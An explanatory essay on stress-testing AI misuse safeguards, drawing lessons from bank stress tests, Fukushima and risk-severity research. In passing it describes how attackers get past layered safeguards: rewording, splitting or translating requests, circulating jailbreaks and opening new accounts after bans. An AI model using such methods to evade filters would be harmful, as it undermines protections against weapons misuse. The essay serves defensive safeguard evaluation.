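# Stress testing AI safety measures: realistic threats, severe scenarios and underestimated harm

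## What is a stress test of an AI safety measure?

A stress test of an AI safety measure is a trial of it under deliberately adverse conditions. People who want the measure to fail attack it with substantial skill, time and money, at a bad moment and when other protections are already down. The testers record whether the measure held and, if it didn't, how much of each resource the attackers needed to break it. Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators ran such tests long before AI developers did.

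AI developers have needed stress tests only since their models became able to help with serious harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates two arguments a developer can make for releasing a model: that the model can't help with such harm, or that it can but the developer's precautions keep people from using that ability. Companies relied on the first argument until about May 2025, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). By that August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might be able to give extremists, though not states, substantial help with bioweapons. From then on, the case for releasing those models depended on the precautions working.

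### The basic terms

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability that a harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm (European Commission, *Article 3*). Severity is the size of the harm, regardless of how likely it is. A one-in-ten chance each year of an accident that kills 100 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of one that kills 10,000 both come to ten expected deaths a year, but the second accident is a hundred times as severe.

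A safety measure, or mitigation, is anything done to lower the likelihood or severity of harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collected 831 of them from 13 published frameworks. Many do not act on a model directly, including the 30% that fall under governance and oversight, such as board structures and protection for whistleblowers. A safeguard is a technical safety measure on a system already in use, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A stockpile of antidotes is not a safeguard, but it is a safety measure because it reduces the severity of harm.

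A threat model states who or what could cause the harm, with what skill, money, time and access, and by what route. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in computer security the term means the threats to a system, whereas in AI risk management it sometimes means the threats that a system poses to everyone else. The second, wider meaning applies here.

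A scenario adds specific events to the threat model. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which a moderately resourced criminal group uses AI to harvest the email addresses of small firms, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. Attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money to ransom. A safety measure might or might not break this chain of events at each step.

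Residual risk is the risk that remains once safety measures are in place. It is seldom zero, and developers do not usually claim it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the factors that shape a developer's choice of measures include target levels of residual risk, the setting in which people will use the model and the abilities of likely attackers. Under the standards that Ziosi and colleagues review, a developer assesses the risk again after adding its measures. If too much risk remains, the developer adds more measures, halts the release or withdraws the product.

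### An assistant with three protections

Suppose an AI assistant that anyone can use online is built on a model that knows enough biology to help a beginner towards a weapon. To prevent misuse, its developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests (refusal training), runs separate programs that check its inputs and outputs (filters), and bans accounts.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant of this kind. An input filter rejects and logs any request it classes as harmful. If a request passes, the model may refuse it. If the model answers, an output filter checks the request and answer together and can block the answer. A user who keeps making suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities.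 The hypothetical developer also checks users' identities, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and retrains the model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks.

### Three kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do. For the assistant, evaluators would remove the refusals and filters and ask hard questions about laboratory work. One such evaluation, the VCT, has 322 scenario-based questions, written by virologists with doctorates, on the know-how needed to work in a virology laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the VCT, as well as trials that compare people who have access to a model with a control group that does not. A high score is a warning, but it does not measure risk. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluations of this type, makes explicit that harm also depends on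 where the developer deploys the model, what the user intends and what filtering follows. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers use capability results to make decisions about risk, with little guidance on how to do so.

An ordinary safeguard test measures how often the protected assistant refuses a fixed list of requests already known to be bad. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports how often Grok 4 responded to the harmful queries in a refusal dataset, and xAI concluded that the model refused almost all of them with its additional safeguards. (The card also reports how often malicious tools and users succeeded in hijacking the model, which is closer to a stress test.) A fixed list is quick to run and easy to repeat, and it will catch a misconfigured filter, but it doesn't include an opponent who sees the refusals and tries again.

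In a stress test, attackers change their approach when the assistant blocks a request. They may split the request into innocent-looking pieces, translate it into another language, or open a new account after a ban. The testers may also deliberately make conditions worse, for example by switching off the input filter or assuming that a working jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to comply with requests it should refuse) is already circulating.

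An example with invented numbers shows the point of switching layers off. Suppose the input filter, the refusal training and the output filter each stop nine in ten dangerous requests. If their failures are unrelated, one request in a thousand gets through all three. If the same style of rewording defeats all three because the developer trained them on similar examples, one in ten gets through. Testing each layer separately would give the same results in both cases.

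Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that shows how far a known-bad list can fall short. Entrants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent production models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. That makes it hard to treat a near-perfect refusal score as evidence of how a model will respond to determined users. However, the count doesn't give a failure rate or show how many of the attacks would have helped anyone do real damage.

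The result of a stress test depends partly on the attacker. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) explains that the failure rate testers observe varies with the attackers' knowledge, capabilities, strategy and budget, and that no finite set of attacks covers everything an adversary could try. A test that finds no failures is therefore evidence about one particular search. A single verified case in which a model gives usable help with a chemical weapon can justify restricting access, whatever the failure rate. But a test result does little to support a claim that the assistant is safe unless testers report who attacked it and for how long. Clymer and colleagues account for this effort by plotting the hours each attacker spends against the number of harmful requests the attacker gets the assistant to fulfil.

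The attackers in such a test are usually called a red team. Saeri and colleagues found that the frameworks they compared use "red teaming" for different activities by different people. The term covers attempts to draw out a model's abilities as well as attempts to defeat its safeguards, so a developer that reports having red-teamed its assistant may have run any of the tests above.

### Five steps, and how each can go soft

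*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step procedure for judging safeguards against misuse. The institute, which tests AI systems, published it before changing its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in. The procedure doesn't cover protection against theft of the model itself. Its steps give a stress test a sensible order, but each leaves room for an optimistic assumption, so a developer can follow all five and still overestimate its safeguards.

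The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests turning a rule for users ("users are not allowed to...") into a requirement on the safeguards ("safeguards must prevent users from being able to..."), and naming the attackers and assumptions behind it. For the assistant, the requirement might be that the safeguards keep a novice from getting meaningful help with a biological weapon. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It would be optimistic to assume that only novices matter. If a trained microbiologist, or five friends with pooled savings, could also gain from the assistant, a test against novices would not measure that risk. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer defend a separate claim that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping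 novices along one specified route.

The second step is to describe the safeguards. The institute sorts them into system safeguards, which stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system; access safeguards, which keep attackers off the system; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other two effective over time. The assistant's refusal training and filters are system safeguards, and its account bans are access safeguards. It has only these three basic protections, so writing out the list shows that it has no maintenance safeguards. Whether a banned user stays away depends on how hard it is to open another account, which a hopeful developer would overlook. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example therefore checks identities and has a separate red team try to get round the checks.

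The developer then needs evidence. The institute accepts several sorts, including red-team exercises on the whole system or its parts, runs on existing datasets and automated attacks. It wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. This evidence can overstate how well a safeguard works in many ways. The developer might hire a red team less able than the attackers it stands in for, or choose test requests that resemble the ones it used to train the filters. It might also credit a safeguard with results that something else produced. If the testers run the input filter with the assistant behind it and count every refusal as the filter's, they include refusals that the model would have given without any filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on this problem, describes earlier protections that seemed to work well because of how researchers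 measured them. It cites Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who showed in 2018 that a whole family of defences for machine-learning systems had seemed robust only because the evaluation was broken.

The fourth step is a plan for regular reassessment, because safeguards that work at release may not work six months later. New jailbreaks appear, and the number of people trying them grows. In an account of its own testing, the AI Security Institute also names outside advances that can change an assessment's conclusions, such as new software for running models as agents and newly discovered ways round safeguards. The assistant's developer may not notice when something has gone wrong, because the filters log only what they catch. Requests that pass both filters aren't logged as incidents, and if the attacker keeps the method private, the developer won't find it online either. Clymer and colleagues assume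 that their developer can identify a rising risk and correct it within a month, but they say the month is an arbitrary placeholder.

In the last step, the developer uses the evidence and the plan to justify the conclusion that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, redacted where necessary. The developer can write it as a safety case, like the one Clymer and colleagues construct, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The easiest mistake at this stage is to conclude that there is no way through the safeguards because the testers found none. If ten people attacked the assistant for two weeks and failed, the developer knows only that those ten people could not get through in that time. *The Illusion of Evaluation* asks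 decision-makers to state the attackers, the budget, the acceptable level of uncertainty and the routes of attack that the test left out. Ziosi and colleagues are more doubtful about the safety case format. They argue that a safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of, and that relying on one could create a false sense of safety about failures that are hard to predict and very damaging.

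### Two ways a test can mislead

Every optimistic assumption in those five steps makes the assistant look harder to misuse than it is.

A test can also underestimate the harm that follows when safeguards fail. The five steps in the institute's summary assess whether the safeguards work, and they account for the size of the harm only through the requirement the developer chose at the start. A developer could measure the assistant's defences honestly and still badly underestimate the risk by assuming that a successful misuse would poison one household when it could start an epidemic.

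Risk is likelihood times severity, so errors in the two multiply. Suppose the developer puts the yearly chance of a successful attack at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100, and expects 50 deaths when there would be 5,000. It would estimate the residual risk at 0.05 expected deaths a year, when the true figure is 50. The two errors are also probably linked, since a developer that expects little harm has little reason to pay for a hard test.

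## How did stress tests of banks and nuclear plants miss the worst case?

Bank supervisors use stress tests to check whether a bank has enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. They choose a run of bad years, calculate what the bank would lose, and see how much capital would be left. Nuclear engineers compare the worst earthquake or flood they consider credible with what a plant can withstand. Both kinds of test can go wrong when testers choose the bad case or when they model the losses or damage it would cause. In the United States before 2008, in Ireland in 2010 and at Fukushima in 2011, events turned out worse than the case the testers had chosen.

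### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac always passed

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are US government-sponsored companies that buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. A 1992 law created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), which had to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test, which came into force in 2002.

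Every quarter, each company had to show that it could survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions with capital to spare. OFHEO based the credit conditions on the worst mortgage losses on record in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population. Those losses came from loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and OFHEO assumed that house prices would follow the path they had taken in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993. Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded in 2002 that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

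Both companies passed in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, the last ending in June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO, the companies' regulator, had used loans made between 1979 and 1997 to estimate how often borrowers default. It never re-estimated the model, although lenders changed their practices, and defaults during the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted. When the economists updated the model every quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores, it showed a shortage of capital about a year before the collapse.

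The house-price scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed a fall of 11% from peak to trough, but the real fall was 18%. Worse, its scenario had prices rising by 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad. Running the updated model with the real price path shows the shortage at the end of 2006, almost two years before the collapse.

Frame and colleagues don't treat the 11% figure as a flaw in itself. Hardly anyone expected prices to fall 18% nationally, and a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure might cost more than the extra stability is worth. It's much harder to defend a stress scenario that begins with two and a half years of rising prices.

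Even the improved test covers only the loans already on the books, because OFHEO assumed that the companies would do no new business. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have counted them. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave new business out because any assumption about future loans would be speculative. It was right about that, but leaving those loans out amounted to assuming that they would cause no losses.

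OFHEO had little power to make the test harder. Congress set its budget every year, and the two companies it regulated, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. While OFHEO was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts, Congress made the agency's 2005 funding conditional on replacing its director.

### Disaster myopia, and a banker's simpler explanation

Commercial banks ran their own stress tests before 2008, and these failed too. Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three reasons in a February 2009 speech, *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009). The first was disaster myopia, the tendency to underestimate the chance of bad outcomes, particularly rare ones. The longer it is since a disaster, the less likely people think another one is, and eventually they treat the chance as zero. Haldane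 cites a 1986 paper by Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring on disaster myopia in international banking.

Better computers made this worse by letting banks feed their models huge amounts of recent data, nearly all of it from the calm decade that ended in 2007. British regulators required banks to simulate a once-in-25-years slump. As of 2007, the economy had shrunk by 1.4% in the worst of the previous 25 years, but in records going back to 1857, once-in-25-years slumps averaged 3.8%. A bank could therefore follow the rule while preparing for a recession little more than a third as deep as that average.

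The error was larger for more severe disasters. Haldane calculated what an insurer would have charged in 2007 for protection against falls in British share prices if it had relied on data from the calm decade. It would have charged about 45% too little for protection that started at the current price, and nearly 90% too little for protection that paid out only once prices had halved. The long record has a heavier tail than the short one, meaning that extreme movements are more common in it.

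Haldane's second reason was that each bank tested itself as if every other bank would be fine. In a crisis, the prices of different assets tend to fall together, and one bank's failure or forced sales hurt the rest. When he recalculated the risk to large British banks, assuming that other institutions were in trouble at the same time, the median rose by around 40%, and the risk to some banks almost doubled.

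The third problem was incentives. Some years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, asked a group of banks what stresses they normally tested for, and these turned out to be very modest. One banker explained that nobody had any reason to run a severe test and show it to management, because if such a shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Later, when supervisors asked banks to run a scenario much like the crisis then under way, some replied that it would take months. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to deal with regulators rather than to manage risk.

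This is one official's account, and he describes his calculations as illustrative. But the banker's explanation matters for choosing a remedy. A longer historical record will help if testers pick mild scenarios because they have forgotten how bad things can get, but not if they do so because severe scenarios would only cause them trouble.

### The Irish banks that passed in July 2010

By 2010 European supervisors knew about these failures. The Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS, 2010) tested 91 banks that held 65% of the European market's assets. To pass, a bank had to keep its Tier 1 ratio (its better-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) above 6% until the end of 2011. The legal minimum was 4%. In the adverse scenario the economy fell 3% short of forecasts over two years, and in the harshest version governments also had to pay more to borrow.

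In the EU's 2010 stress tests, 84 of 91 banks passed, and the seven that failed needed €3.5 billion between them. But the scenario did not include a default by any euro area government. According to the BIS Quarterly Review's *EU bank stress tests* (2010), the testers therefore applied no stress to the prices of government bonds that banks held for the long term, which made up the vast bulk of their government bonds. The testers also counted about €197 billion of capital that governments had already put into the banks.

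Ireland's two largest banks were among those that passed. The Irish Times' *Bank shares rise on stress tests* reports that Allied Irish Banks (AIB) passed by €352 million and Bank of Ireland by €933 million, and that both banks' shares rose that day. AIB's pass depended on the assumption, reported in RTÉ's *AIB & BoI pass European stress tests*, that it would raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year.

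In September 2010, the Irish central bank told AIB to raise another €3 billion. A state agency was taking over the banks' bad loans at a discount, and the discount on AIB's loans was larger than the central bank had allowed for, according to a statement carried by ForexLive. By the end of November, AIB and Bank of Ireland were both waiting for a rescue, as the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010) reported. The European Union and the International Monetary Fund agreed to support Ireland with loans worth €85 billion. The following March, the central bank told four Irish banks to raise €24 billion, including €13.3 billion for AIB and €5.2 billion for Bank of Ireland, according to its *Capital and Liquidity Results Published for Banking Sector* (2011).

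The €24 billion does not measure what the July test missed, because the Irish exercise covered three years instead of two, used stricter definitions of capital and added a buffer, and Ireland's position had worsened in between. In July, Irish supervisors had applied higher loss rates than CEBS required. Economist Michael Schroeder told Deutsche Welle (2010) that he did not think the crisis invalidated the test, because the banks had already passed some of their problems to the government when the supervisors tested them. But he criticized the test for stressing each bank separately.

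His defence reveals the test's weakest assumption, that the state was certain to pay its debts. The banks looked healthier because the state had taken on some of their losses. But in Ireland the cost of saving the banks got the state into trouble, so a scenario without a government default could not capture the danger of the two failing together.

### A higher wave than the plant was built for

Designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on the coast of north-eastern Japan, allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres. In 2002 the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised the estimate to 5.7 metres. On 11 March 2011, after a magnitude 9.0 earthquake offshore, a 14-metre wave hit the plant, Dawn reported.

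The plant had 13 emergency diesel generators to power its cooling systems if the grid failed. One was out of service for maintenance, and the flood left only one of the other 12 working, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency report *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission* (2011). Water also reached the batteries of two reactors, leaving their operators without working instruments or light in the control room. The fuel melted in three reactors.

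Nuclear plants rely on defence in depth, which means several levels of protection that are supposed to fail independently. At Fukushima, one flood overcame the first three levels at once, as the IAEA explained in its fuller 2015 report. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. More generators in the same low-lying place would have done little to prevent it.

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had estimated the tsunami hazard mainly from historical earthquake records and recent tsunamis in Japan. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9 earthquake was credible off that coast, although comparable ones had struck similar geological settings elsewhere within a few decades. Like the bankers, the designers relied on too short a record. But TEPCO, the plant's operator, had also made a trial calculation using a model that an official Japanese research body proposed in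 2002, and the results were close to the flood levels of March 2011. The company was still carrying out further evaluations when the tsunami struck, and it had not added any protection. Japanese regulations didn't require it to reassess such hazards.

The shaking from the earthquake also went well beyond what the designers had assumed, yet the IAEA found no sign that it affected the plant's main safety features. The agency credits Japan's conservative approach to designing nuclear plants against earthquakes, which left a wide safety margin. The plant had no comparable margin against floods, which is why underestimating the flooding led to disaster.

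### What supervisors changed

In February 2009, the same month as Haldane's speech, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups. Investors widely believed the results. Frame and colleagues say this was in large part because a bank that came up short and could not raise capital privately could get it from the Treasury. Supervisors could therefore report bad news without setting off the collapse they were trying to prevent. OFHEO, by contrast, had no power to set minimum capital standards or wind up a failed company. The Federal Reserve later made the tests annual and used them to set large banks' capital requirements.

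Haldane's proposals addressed his three reasons fairly directly. He wanted the authorities to design extreme scenarios because they should be less prone to disaster myopia than the banks, though he admitted that the calm decade had misled officials too. All banks would regularly run the same scenarios. Supervisors would use the results in a second round to see what would happen if every bank sold assets or hoarded cash at once. Banks' risk committees would have to consider the results, and executives would have to explain how they planned to respond.

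The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published 21 principles on stress testing in 2009. It told banks to include highly damaging events and to run reverse stress tests, which start from the bank's failure and work back to what could cause it. In 2018 the committee replaced these principles with nine broader ones, which call for sufficiently severe scenarios, the use of results in business decisions, and regular challenge to the models. Such principles leave a lot to whoever applies them. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the 2018 EU test had left out some risky banks and did not guarantee a minimum severity for every country. The simulated shocks were milder than those of the 2008 crisis, according to EUbusiness' *EU bank stress test too feeble*. The auditors also found that the European Banking Authority,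 which ran the test, relied heavily on national supervisors and lacked the staff and money to oversee them properly.

Nuclear regulators put more effort into checking each other. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, the leaders of the EU countries asked for stress tests of Europe's plants. The tests covered some 147 reactors in 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*. They dealt with natural hazards, the loss of safety systems and the handling of severe accidents. One aim was to find "cliff-edge" points beyond which a serious accident would be unavoidable. Knowing how much a plant can take before it fails is useful even if the official estimate of the worst flood is wrong.

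*Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), by the European Commission and ENSREG, the group of European nuclear safety regulators, describes the review's three layers. Each operator assessed its own plants and proposed improvements. The national regulator then reviewed the operator's work and could impose requirements. Lastly, 80 reviewers from 24 countries questioned each regulator about its report, and teams of eight spent several days in each country and visited plants. One purpose of this last step, according to ENSREG, was to check that nobody had overlooked an important problem. Such a review might have brought TEPCO's trial calculation to light while there was still time to act on it.

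The European Commission concluded from the tests that nearly all of Europe's plants needed some improvements, although World Nuclear News' *Stress tests show room for EU improvement* reports that some regulators were unhappy with how it drew its conclusions. The process had limits. Countries took part voluntarily, and the Commission stressed that operators and national regulators were responsible for assessing safety. Senior regulators ran the peer review, so the people judging each regulator did the same job elsewhere and would be reviewed themselves. Austria abstained from endorsing the final report, according to Modern Power Systems.

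### Should supervisors publish the test in advance?

A stress test that sets a bank's capital requirement can cost the bank billions. Bankers argue that they should be able to see the model behind the requirement, check it for mistakes and plan for the result. Investors and academics can also find errors if they can see the equations. Mark Kinsey, OFHEO's acting director, took this view, telling Congress in 1999 that his agency's model "can't be a black box".

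The law required OFHEO to describe its test precisely enough for anyone with the data to run it, so the agency published every equation and parameter. Frame and colleagues argue that this did harm in two ways. Every material change had to go through public rulemaking, which helps explain why the model stayed as it was. Because the companies knew exactly what the test measured, they could also treat it as a compliance exercise and take risks that it didn't capture well, and they had less reason to build good risk models of their own.

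The Federal Reserve long kept the details of its models from the banks, partly to avoid this. But in October 2025 it proposed to publish the models and to take public comment on them and on the scenarios before running the test.

OFHEO's experience counts only partly against that proposal, because it combined full publication with a weak regulator and a model that nobody updated for years. Frame and colleagues show that updating the model alone would have given a warning considerably earlier. A supervisor that re-estimates its models every year and changes the scenario would avoid much of that damage, but banks could still arrange their holdings to look good under a scenario they have already seen.

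Publishing information after a test carries less of this risk. CEBS released each bank's holdings of European government debt along with the 2010 results, so investors who thought a default possible could work out how it would affect each bank. The BIS Quarterly Review reports that investors welcomed this, even though critics thought the test too easy. In 2011 the Central Bank of Ireland had an outside firm, BlackRock Solutions, estimate the banks' loan losses, and published the data so independent analysts could check the reasoning.

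The same distinction is useful for AI. If developers know the exact requests in a safeguard test beforehand, they can train a model to refuse those requests without making it much harder to misuse. Publishing the methods and results afterwards doesn't give developers this advantage, although it might help attackers.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

OFHEO had nearly two decades of mortgage records, and some of Haldane's financial series go back to the seventeenth century. The testers who used such records still chose the wrong period, but critics could point to the longer record. Nobody has a comparable history of serious harm from AI systems. Models also change every few months, so a tester may learn little about the next one from losses caused by an old one. AI scenarios therefore have to rest much more on reasoning about what could happen, and it's harder to prove that reasoning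 too optimistic before something goes wrong.

Banks also have an agreed unit for their safety margin. When the German bank Hypo Real Estate failed the 2010 test, the result showed that it needed another €1.2 billion of capital. A euro of capital absorbs a euro of loss, whatever caused the loss. AI developers have no equivalent unit. A second output filter may stop most of what the first one misses or almost none of it, and it does nothing about a harm that neither filter was built to detect. A developer that fails a stress test can therefore learn that its safeguards are too weak without learning how much more protection it needs.

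The largest difference between these tests and tests of AI safeguards is that AI safeguards face an opponent who searches for weaknesses. Someone who wants an AI model's help with a weapon is looking for whatever the testers missed, and can pass it on to others within minutes of finding it. Tsunamis don't search for weaknesses, and although banks adjust to the tests they face, they do so to satisfy a supervisor, and few want the system to fail. The closest counterpart in the European nuclear tests was a separate group that studied how well plants would resist a deliberate attack. Its conclusions did not appear in the public report, according to Nuclear Engineering International. AI developers face the same problem of what to publish with most of their safeguard tests, because a detailed account of how a safeguard failed can also serve as instructions for getting past it.

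## Why do people and institutions underestimate severity?

OFHEO's economists, the British banks and the designers of Fukushima Daiichi all worked from records that didn't contain the worst case. Haldane blamed disaster myopia, but someone with a perfect memory could make the same mistake, because for some kinds of harm even a long, accurate record leaves out the events that cause most of the damage. Experts also give ranges that are too narrow, rating scales compress large differences, and people who rate a risk highly are often penalized for it. Some of these problems make a harm look smaller than it is and others make it look less likely, so they need different corrections.

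### Most of the harm can lie outside the record

Losses have a heavy tail when rare, very large events make up much of the expected total. The textbook example is the Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss m and an exponent a. The lower the exponent, the heavier the tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives two formulas for it (his exponent is a + 1):

Chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^a

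Share of expected harm from losses above x = (m/x)^(a−1), if a is greater than 1

If the smallest accident costs $1 million and a is 1.1, the average accident costs $11 million, although half of all accidents cost less than $1.9 million. Accidents costing more than x account for (m/x)^0.1 of the expected harm, which equals one half when x is 1,024 times the minimum. Half the expected harm therefore comes from accidents costing more than about $1 billion, and only one accident in 2,048 is that large. A record of 100 accidents has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case its average loss will be around $5.5 million, half the true average.

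The analyst who relies on that record may know exactly how many accidents happen each year but will misjudge how severe they are, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. With an exponent of 3, by contrast, the most severe 35% of accidents account for half the expected harm, and a record of 100 accidents contains plenty of them.

If the exponent is 1 or less, the expected loss is infinite. For wars between 1816 and 1980, Newman's estimate works out at 0.8, with battle deaths measured relative to the populations of the countries involved. Any real set of wars has a finite average, and no war can kill more people than exist. But with an exponent that low, the average from one period is a poor predictor of the average in the next, because a single enormous war can outweigh all the others.

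People make the problem worse by treating the largest event they remember as the largest possible. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites 1962 research on flood plains, where recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. In the accident example, the largest of 100 losses would typically be about $92 million. A planner who prepared for nothing worse would ignore accidents that account for 64% of the expected harm.

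### The analysis may be wrong

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million is assuming that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when an estimate is this small, the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter far more than the estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

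P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the report has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

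A 1% chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers never warrant retraction.

Long arguments are even more likely to contain an error. A 1999 analysis estimated the risk that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. The estimate was below two in a billion per year of operation, and it relied on about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of at least one error about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

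A flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean there is any danger. The safety case for that collider had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the machine had been running for five years. They argued that the Earth's survival so far is weak evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

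Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody really knows how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument failed, and this is the formula's weak point. If that chance is one in 100,000 instead of 1%, the overall risk in the example stays at about one in a million. The formula gives a good reason to distrust very small risk estimates, but it can't produce more accurate ones.

Ord and colleagues accept that a mistake in an ordinary risk estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as higher. But an estimate of one in a million can be too low by much more than it can be too high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to risky experiments, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10^−40. It's hard to imagine human reasoning reliable enough to support a number like that.

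Independent arguments help more than more precise estimates. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider relied on the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, but they also used the long lives of dense stars to show that any black holes that failed to evaporate would grow too slowly to matter.

The formula concerns likelihood, but analysts can misjudge the size of an event in the same way. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because one form of lithium in the bomb reacted in ways they had left out of their calculations. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Suppose a safety team predicts that an accident would kill 50 people, but there's a 5% chance it has overlooked something that would raise the toll to 10,000. The expected toll is then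 about 550, eleven times the prediction.

### Experts give ranges that are too narrow

When people give a range that they think has a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, the range should miss 2% of the time. Slovic and colleagues report that in experiments with many kinds of people and questions, such ranges missed between 20% and 50% of the time. In 1969 Alpert and Raiffa found that even 50% ranges, which should miss half the time, missed twice as often as they hit.

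Professional knowledge does little to prevent overconfidence. Seven internationally known engineers once predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each also gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of including the actual height, and none of the ranges included it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made their errors independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

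*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey of 140 British experts, including epidemiologists, statisticians and doctors. Their median forecast for Covid-19 deaths in the country by the end of the year was 30,000, but the official count was 75,346. The experts also gave ranges meant to have a 75% chance of containing the true figure, but only 36% of the ranges did. The public did worse, with a median forecast of 20,000 and only 10% of ranges containing the true figure. However, the experts overestimated how deadly the infection was worldwide, with a median of 10 deaths per 1,000 infections against a later estimate of about 4.6.

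Overconfident experts can miss in either direction. Overconfidence is still a reason to expect underestimates of severity, because a death toll can't fall below zero but can exceed the best guess many times over. For example, an expert's best guess might be 1,000 deaths, with a 50% range of 500 to 2,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that half the guess is as likely as double, the expected toll is about 1,700, and there is a 1% chance of more than 11,000 deaths.

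In *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman proposes that people correct the range that comes naturally by making it one and a half times as wide, using a logarithmic scale for quantities that can't be negative. This widens the expert's range to roughly 350 to 2,800. The best guess stays the same, but the expected toll nearly doubles to 3,300, and there is now a 1% chance of more than 36,000 deaths.

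Gelman doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Someone who knows about overconfidence may have already widened their range, and when Gelman sent the idea to Jon Baron, Baron replied that no mathematical fix would work consistently. Quick feedback probably helps more. Weather forecasters can become very well calibrated because they find out the next day whether they were right, but people who estimate disasters rarely get that feedback.

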